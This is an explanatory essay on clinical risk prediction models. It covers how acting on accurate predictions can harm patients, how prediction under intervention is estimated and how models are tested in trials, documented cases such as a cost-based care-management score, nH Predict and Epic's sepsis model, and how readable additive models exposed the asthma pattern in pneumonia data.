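Suppose an insurer forecasts that about 50 of next year's 1,000 patients with asthma will die. The insurer doesn't plan to change their care, so hospitals go on treating them intensively, and the forecast is right. If a doctor sends the same patients home because of the forecast, they lose the intensive care that made it accurate.

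The harm depends on how someone uses the prediction, so an insurer can make the same mistake as the doctor. If it refused to pay for hospital stays for patients with a predicted risk below 6%, it would be making a treatment decision, and the same 150 extra deaths would result.

Researchers often develop a model without deciding how it will be used. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises clinical researchers for treating prediction as an end in itself instead of judging it by the treatment choices it leads to. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that follow patients over time, warns that a model can be excellent at forecasting outcomes under existing care and still fail to predict what would happen under different care.

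### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the asthma example, the hospital would discover the model's failure if it used the model and kept track of the patients at home, because the model predicted 50 deaths and 200 occurred. In other situations, acting on a prediction harms patients and also makes the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens.

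In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. As a result, the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help and gives it to those it does not help.

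To see the effect on the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, the same number with slow-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones would. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The policy would therefore look like a success if it were judged by the AUC.

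The formal setting has one treatment, one binary outcome, and one characteristic that divides patients into two groups. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and *harmful* if one of the groups does worse than before.

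Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the model will always be self-fulfilling, whatever its initial AUC. Whether the model is harmful depends on whether doctors stop treating a group that benefits or start treating a group that the treatment harms. This doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so even a successful external validation can't guarantee that treating patients according to the model is safe.

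Someone who knows how doctors treated patients before can use the change in AUC to work out whether the policy did harm:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
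| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the third row and the asthma example in the first. Suppose the hospital also has 1,000 patients without asthma, who stay in hospital and have a 10% risk of death there. Before the patients with asthma are sent home, the model correctly ranks those without asthma as higher risk, and its AUC is 0.59. Once the patients with asthma are at home, their death rate is 20%, so the ranking is wrong and the AUC falls to 0.40, worse than guessing. The radiotherapy model harms people by rating them as beyond help, and the asthma model by rating them as safe. Only the asthma model's harm would show up as a fall in AUC, and by then about 150 more people would have died.

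A falling AUC can also mean that a model is helping patients, as the second row shows. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

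Calibration is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model was calibrated on past records and doctors then use it to treat the groups differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that it can stay calibrated only if, for each group, the treatment is the same as before or makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model with good calibration both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

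"Useless" seems too strong for pneumonia, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. The goal of the Pittsburgh project was to find patients for whom a hospital stay made no difference, so that they could be more comfortable at home and the health system could save money. A model that picked out exactly those patients would achieve that goal and stay calibrated, without changing anyone's risk of death.

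Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited, because real models use many characteristics and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The Pittsburgh project's inpatient records fit the assumption that everyone is treated if the treatment is hospital admission, but not if it is intensive care, which doctors presumably gave to only some patients. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, but simulations can't show how common such models are in hospitals. Doctors do sometimes use predictions to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile.

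Retraining a self-fulfilling model on new records can make it worse. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient and others like them go without it and die. When the developers retrain the model on those deaths, its predicted chance of survival for such patients falls to zero.

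A prediction can interfere with learning from patient records even when it doesn't change any patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was correct, but the record looks the same as that of a patient who died but whom treatment would have saved.

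*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This could slow the cycle in the ECMO case, but it would leave the model with less data to learn from. The change would not correct the asthma pattern, which came from ordinary medical care before any model existed.

### Predicting risk under a chosen treatment

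A more direct solution is to build a model that predicts what would happen under each option, which researchers call *prediction under intervention*. For an asthma patient in the invented example, it would predict a 5% risk in hospital and a 20% risk at home. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, points out that the best decision depends on the difference between these risks, which it calls the causal effect of the intervention. Here the difference is 15 percentage points. A patient with a 20% risk in both places would gain nothing from admission, despite having the same risk at home as the asthma patient. Hatton and colleagues wanted something close to this when they objected to severity scores.

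In 1997, Cooper and colleagues similarly planned to use data on people treated at home as well as in hospital, and to predict outcomes separately for the two settings. But splitting the records by setting and fitting two models isn't enough, because doctors choose whom to send home. If they send home only the patients with asthma who look well, few of those patients will die, and the "home" model will predict a low risk for everyone with asthma.

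One way to correct for this is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of patient whom doctors rarely sent home. Suppose that, of 100 patients who were breathing fast, doctors treated 10 at home and four of them died. Of 100 who were breathing normally, doctors treated 50 at home and one died. The raw death rate at home is 5 out of 60, or 8.3%. But each fast-breathing patient treated at home represents ten patients of that kind, and each normally breathing patient treated at home represents two, so the corrected estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 200, or 21%.

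The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Among patients with the same recorded findings, the choice between home and hospital must be as good as random. Statisticians call this the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and researchers often can't test it with the data. It fails if doctors relied on something they didn't write down, such as how exhausted a patient looked. If the ten fast-breathing patients went home because they looked stronger than the other 90, even 21% is too low.

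Reweighting also requires some patients of each kind under each treatment. If doctors had never sent a fast-breathing patient home, there would be no home-treated patients of that kind to give extra weight to. All 14,199 patients were treated in hospital, so reweighting their records could not show the risk of treatment at home. That estimate would have to come from other patients or from an assumption.

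Recent work has made progress on treatments whose effects researchers understand better. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies such models to the records of 4 million people in Britain, including predictions of their risk if they took drugs for high blood pressure. One model gave inconsistent estimates when the same person returned for another visit. Another solved this without losing its ability to rank patients by risk. The framework represents a treatment through the risk factors it changes, such as blood pressure, and assumes that researchers already know which factors cause which. This approach is easier to defend for a well-studied drug than for hospital admission, which combines oxygen, drugs, monitoring and nursing differently for each patient.

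### Testing the tool in a trial

A randomised trial of the model, which Cooper and colleagues suggested in 1997, avoids most of these assumptions. Randomly chosen doctors would have access to the model when deciding where to treat people with pneumonia. The model would prove useful if these doctors treated more patients at home than the other doctors did, and their patients did at least as well. Doctors would still make every decision, so no patient would be sent home at random.

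Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a *cluster-randomised trial* the best test available. Researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as hospitals or teams, to work with or without the model. The trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the model, so it doesn't matter whether the predictions are causal or whether the AUC goes up or down. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is a weaker test, since other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

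Balcarcel and colleagues write that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, treatments or model may have changed. They add that a result from one group of hospitals may not hold in others where doctors treat patients differently or follow the model's advice less often.

An average result can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose doctors use the model for 10,000 patients in one arm of a trial, and send home all 300 who have asthma. At the rates in the invented example, 45 more of those 300 would die. If the model prevented 45 deaths among the other 9,700 patients, the trial would show no difference in mortality and more patients treated at home, which meets the 1997 standard for success. The researchers would see the harm only if they looked at patients with asthma separately, and they would need a reason to do so.

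The Pittsburgh researchers would have had a reason to check how their neural network handled asthma, but not to check for other patterns it had learned. A trial might have revealed some of those patterns, but only after the affected patients had gone home.

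## Which clinical algorithms have directed patients to less care?

The Pittsburgh researchers never used their neural network to decide anyone's care, so its asthma problem affected no patients. American hospitals and insurers have since used other algorithms on millions of people, and researchers, regulators and a court have examined a few of them closely. In the best-documented case, the software made accurate predictions but had been built to predict the wrong thing.

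### A score trained on spending

Many American health systems run care management programs for people with several serious illnesses. These programs provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients, assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

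In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th.

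The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill the patients turned out to be. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

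The scores predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked calibration separately for each group would have found no problem.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Spending reflects the care people get, so a group that gets less than it needs will look healthier than it is, much as patients with asthma looked safe in the pneumonia records because they got extra care.

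### How much does the target matter?

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients had during the year, which could not have been known in advance.

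A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

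Doctors did little to correct the scores. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

A count of illnesses is a better target, but it can also make people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because they have fewer recorded diagnoses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program selects. Neither the simulation nor the retrained models show how much harm patients suffered by missing the program.

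### Would a readable score have exposed the fault?

Here is an invented cost model that anyone can read:

next year's cost = $1,000 + 0.5 × (last year's cost) + $2,000 × (number of chronic illnesses)

Two patients each have diabetes and heart failure. One saw specialists regularly, and treatment cost $12,000 last year. The other couldn't get time off work to see specialists, and treatment cost $7,000. The formula predicts costs of $11,000 for the first patient and $8,500 for the second, so the patient who went without specialist care gets lower priority.

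Each term in the formula looks reasonable, because illness costs money and patients with high costs last year tend to have high costs again. A doctor reading it would find nothing as odd as asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. The fault is that the model predicts cost instead of need, which a doctor could learn without seeing any of the weights. The target was hardly secret, since Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

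The researchers needed data linking the scores to patients' health, which outsiders rarely get. They also knew the software's inputs and target, so they could explain the gap once they found it. A readable formula would have made the gap easier to explain, but without the health records they might never have looked for an explanation.

Some readable formulas have also put Black patients at a disadvantage. A standard formula for kidney function included an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, this adjustment could restrict Black patients' access to care, including kidney transplants. Suppose patients can join a transplant list when their estimate falls to 20. If the adjustment raises a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 21, that patient has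 to wait until their kidneys get worse.

Doctors have had a similar problem with race adjustments in lung tests. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how lung disease went undiagnosed in a disproportionate number of Black patients, and how an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret the results. The adjustments were visible, but many doctors thought they were medically sound, so being able to read a model helps only if the reader recognises the mistake.

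### Predicting the length of a nursing stay

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more of the money when it pays for less care. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means they must approve a service before they pay for it.

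nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It draws on a database of about 6 million patients to estimate what care a patient will need after leaving hospital and how long they will stay in a facility, as Thubron, in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*, reports. What the estimate decides is in dispute.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports their allegations that the company used nH Predict to override doctors, knew the tool had a 90% error rate, and counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. A naviHealth spokesman replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is a guide that helps the company tell providers what care a patient may need. He said that coverage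 depends on federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

One of the two patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. It also reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

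If that report is right, the target could cause harm even if the tool were accurate. Suppose nH Predict correctly estimates that patients like Lokken have a median stay of 20 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 20, it cuts short the care of about half of them, because they need longer than the median. For a single patient, 1% of 20 days is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average over many patients, staff would have had more room to extend individual stays.

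If some of the 6 million patients in the database left a facility because their insurer stopped paying, their records show how long their care was paid for, which may be less time than they needed. A tool trained on those stays would predict short ones. Nobody outside the company has shown that this happened, but it is the first thing to check in any model trained on past lengths of stay.

### What investigators found about denials

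*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation, was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

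The company was automating parts of its review process during this period. In early 2021 it tested a different model, which made reviews faster and led to more denials. According to the minutes of a company meeting, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A presentation from January 2022 gave the example of a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital.

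This evidence does not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. The Senate staff's data do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people, and the staff called the figures troubling in either case.

Federal inspectors have since found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and refused 14% of those it handled, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. naviHealth's higher refusal rate is consistent with the families' claims, but its patients may have differed from the others, and the figures don't show how often nH Predict influenced a decision.

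UnitedHealth also refused many requests for care for which it does not use the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) states that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities and 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that these are the most expensive types of care after a hospital stay. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to refuse them, with or without an algorithm.

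CVS's documents show that cost can also affect what an insurer counts as an error. The company tested a model designed to approve as many requests as possible, and found that it threatened profits by approving cases the company thought should be refused. In later documents, CVS called these "Mistake" approvals. The Pittsburgh group had instead set a higher penalty for recommending too little care than for recommending too much. The two organisations could have used the same learning method and still ended up with opposite recommendations.

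### Why a 97% reversal rate is not an error rate

The lawsuit's figure of 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The federal inspectors found that insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, and 97% of those that naviHealth had issued.

PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that inspectors examined 19 insurers with 29.3 million members in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. For every 10,000 requests, that is 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals, with 984 denials never appealed.

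If every reversal means that the original denial was wrong, then between 17% (205) and 99% of the 1,200 denials were wrong. The low figure assumes that all 984 unappealed denials were right, and the high figure assumes that they were all wrong. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range, because the patients who appealed were not a random sample. They may have had stronger cases than average, or relatives with time to help them appeal, while other patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal.

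At the appeal rate alleged in the lawsuit, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would review the other 99,800 denials again, so the appeals are even weaker evidence of how often denials are wrong. Some reversals may also follow new paperwork that the first reviewer never saw. And because patients don't appeal approvals, the figures leave out any unnecessary care that the insurer approved.

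An appeal also decides whether the insurer should have paid, not whether nH Predict estimated the stay correctly. To measure the error rate of the decisions, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of approvals and denials without knowing what the insurer had decided. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* still treats the high reversal rates as a reason for concern about the initial denials. The delay can harm even patients who win their appeals. HealthDay notes that patients appealing a denial of rehabilitation or long-term hospital care usually wait in hospital, often for five or six days, and risk infections and falls while there.

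### The lawsuit in 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the families to pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the question is whether it kept that promise. The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and its March 2026 order explicitly left that question for later.

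That order required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce records on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of staff who make recommendations about care, and on the internal board that oversees its use of AI. It did not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

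This result suggests that seeing the model's rules would not settle the case. The rules might show which patients get short predictions and why, but they would not show whether a coordinator felt free to ignore a prediction. The staff records might show that.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to make the case a class action on behalf of other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could use. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families say that members overpaid for their insurance because of nH Predict, and the company wants to invoke a rule that limits lawsuits over prices that have been filed with a regulator.

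### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

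Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

The model could not direct anyone to withhold treatment. If it failed to flag a patient, that would lead to less care only if staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance, and the study did not measure how often they did.

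Epic's model was a logistic regression, but the company had not published its weights. Even with the weights, finding the model's AUC in Michigan would have required testing it on patients there, because Epic had developed it on records from three other health systems.

Inspecting the weights could have revealed a different weakness. One input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun testing for sepsis or treating it, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

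The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised its sepsis model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

### Which faults does opacity hide?

A buyer could have asked what the care management software predicted and compared its scores with patients' health, which would have exposed the wrong target without a look inside the model. Readable weights do not show whether a model will perform poorly at another hospital, but hospitals can detect this by testing the model on their own patients, even if it is a black box. Cost pressure affects the people who use a score, so the evidence for it is in staff targets, pay and denial rates.

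Reading a model reveals only some problems with missing data. A reader can spot a term that lowers the predicted risk of patients with no urea measurement. But if the database stores unmeasured results as normal, as the Pittsburgh inpatient records did, the model has no such term. The cost score had no input for missing care.

The fault that is hardest to see in a black-box model is a particular input that pushes the prediction the wrong way, such as asthma in the pneumonia models or antibiotic orders in Epic's. Most of the documented failures are of other kinds, but this kind may be undercounted because researchers mostly find the faults they have a reason to test for. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients because they already suspected a difference, and hospital records included race. If a black-box model underestimated the need for care in a small group that nobody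 had thought to check, it would probably not appear on any list of known cases.

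## How does a readable model expose a dangerous pattern, and how is it corrected?

A hospital testing a black-box model for errors has to choose which groups of patients to check. In the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) argues that people can find surprising patterns in a readable model without choosing a group first, because they can look through everything it has learned. He and his colleagues had tried this in 2015 with data from the pneumonia project's 14,199 inpatients. The asthma pattern showed up on a small graph, and they could remove it by changing one term. Choosing the new value was harder because the records couldn't show how people with asthma and pneumonia do at home.

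### A sum of curves

Logistic regression normally gives each input one weight, so a year of age adds the same amount to the log odds at 30 as at 80. A *generalized additive model* (GAM), a method that the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, uses a curve instead of a weight:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Because y is either 0 or 1, its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The link function g converts this probability to log odds, the scale on which the terms add up. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient. The patient's n inputs are x₁ to xₙ, and each has its own curve, called a shape function. If x₁ is age, f₁ gives the amount to add to the log odds at each age.

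Developers shift every curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value then means the input raises a patient's risk above average, and a negative value means the input lowers it.

A GAM can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. A *GA2M* adds terms for some pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The symbol Σ means "add up". The first sum contains one curve for each input j, and the second contains one term for each chosen pair of inputs i and j. A person can read a pair term as a heat map, with one input along each axis and colour showing the number of points. In the pneumonia model, the pair term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest patients with cancer and declines for older ones, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between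 childhood and adult cancers.

### How a computer draws the curves

The computer starts by giving every patient the baseline risk. It then fits a very small decision tree that uses only one input, say age. Suppose the tree divides patients at 70, and more of the older patients died than the baseline predicts, and fewer of the younger ones. The computer then slightly raises the age curve above 70 and slightly lowers it below. It fits another small tree to the remaining errors using the next input, and so on through all the inputs. Then it returns to age and starts another round.

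This procedure is a form of *boosting*, which builds a model from many small corrections. A setting called the learning rate controls their size. At a rate of 0.01, the computer applies only a hundredth of each tree's correction. Over thousands of rounds, these corrections add up to a detailed curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) explain in *InterpretML* that cycling through the inputs in very small steps keeps their order from affecting the result and reduces problems from correlated inputs.

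The next step is *bagging*, in which the computer repeats the whole procedure on different random samples of the training records and averages the curves. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for pneumonia. The spread of the 100 curves provides error bars, which are wide where the curves differ, often because few patients had values in that range.

After fitting the single-input curves, the computer holds them fixed and adds pairs of inputs to account for the remaining errors. The 46 pneumonia inputs form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, and an algorithm called FAST ranks them by how well they account for those errors. Caruana and colleagues kept the top 10, a number they chose by checking performance on held-out parts of the training data. The finished model had 56 terms, made up of 46 curves and 10 pairs.

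Microsoft's free InterpretML package includes a fast version of this method called the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). To make a prediction, an EBM looks up the points for each of the patient's values, adds them to the baseline and converts the total to a probability.

Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with logistic regression and with two black-box methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models. They used the pneumonia records and a much larger set of records on patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs on the test sets, from highest to lowest for pneumonia:

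| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M's curves account for much of its advantage over logistic regression on pneumonia. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands for the logistic regression, such as 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M these bands instead of exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

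### What the pneumonia curves showed

Besides the asthma pattern, the curves showed a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised these two patterns, but a reader looking for the asthma error would have found them on the same page of graphs.

Other graphs exposed problems in how hospitals had recorded the data. The model treats a patient with no urea measurement as healthier than average. Its heart rate curve is high for rates of 10 to 30 and 125 to 200 but doesn't distinguish between rates in the normal range. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the database had a zero, its code for a normal or unmeasured finding. If a hospital connected this model to a monitor that reported a rate of 80, the model would use a part of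 the curve that no patient data supports. The AUC on the old test set would not reveal this problem, because the test records have the same gap.

The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, then rises to zero at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might come from retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early. The jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the error bars are wide there and it may not be real.

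The drop after 100 has at least three possible explanations, and the graph looks the same under each. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, since very few patients were over 95. Overfitting would be a reason to flatten the curve. They also mention that people who live so long may be unusually hardy, which would be a reason to leave the curve alone. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) suggests that patients get more aggressive care once they reach 100. If so, the drop is dangerous in the same way as the asthma pattern.

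### Correcting the asthma term

A hypothetical 40-year-old man has pneumonia and asthma. The baseline log odds of death are −2.105, which corresponds to the 10.86% death rate among the inpatients. His age term is −0.27, the real model's value for someone his age. The asthma values below are invented, and his other terms are assumed to add up to zero. The hospital admits patients with a predicted risk of 8% or more.

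| Asthma term | Total log odds | Predicted risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as the model learned it | −2.675 | 6.4% | Send home |
| 0, after someone deletes the term | −2.375 | 8.5% | Admit |
| +0.3, after someone redraws it | −2.075 | 11.2% | Admit |

Deleting the asthma term is enough to change the advice at this threshold. At a threshold of 10%, deleting it wouldn't be enough, and the man would stay in hospital only if someone had changed the model so that asthma raised his predicted risk.

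The edit also slightly affects patients without asthma. If a tenth of the training patients had asthma, the asthma term can average zero only if its value for everyone else is +0.033. Deleting the term removes that 0.033, so the predicted risk for a patient without asthma could fall from 8.1% to 7.9%, which changes the recommendation to sending them home. Anyone who edits a model should therefore check every patient whose recommendation changes, including those the edit wasn't meant to protect.

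The records can't show which value is right, although −0.3 fits them best. A value of zero would mean that asthma is unrelated to risk, which few doctors believe. If the risk of death were 5% in intensive care and 20% at home, as in the earlier invented example, the log odds would have to rise by 1.56, about five times the 0.3 added by deleting the term. The edit also doesn't change the baseline or the other 55 terms, which describe patients who were in hospital too.

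Weld proposes a different repair, adding the information that the model lacks. If the records showed whether each patient had recently seen a lung specialist, the model could attribute the benefit of good care to that input, and the asthma term would probably turn positive. The advantage is that the data, rather than an editor, would determine the new value. But this works only if the records include some patients with asthma who had not seen a specialist, for comparison with those who had. The added information must also be available when the doctor decides. Admission to intensive care, the treatment that the project's doctors suspected was behind the pattern, happens too late.

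### Where the same signal can hide

Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because the developer then can't see the problem and will find it harder to correct. The pneumonia records also had an input for wheezing, which is common in asthma. Suppose half of the patients who wheeze have asthma and no other patients do, and that a model trained on both inputs has terms of −0.3 for asthma and +0.1 for wheezing. If the developer removes asthma and trains again, the wheezing term absorbs half of the asthma effect and falls to about 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. Wheezing now appears to make pneumonia safer, even for patients who don't have asthma, and the developer has no asthma graph in which to see why.

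Keeping asthma in the model makes the pattern visible, but other terms may hold part of it, because boosting the inputs in rotation tends to spread a signal over correlated ones. For example, if intensive care had produced a term of −0.3 for asthma and one of −0.1 for chronic lung disease, deleting only the asthma term would leave a quarter of the effect in place for patients with both conditions.

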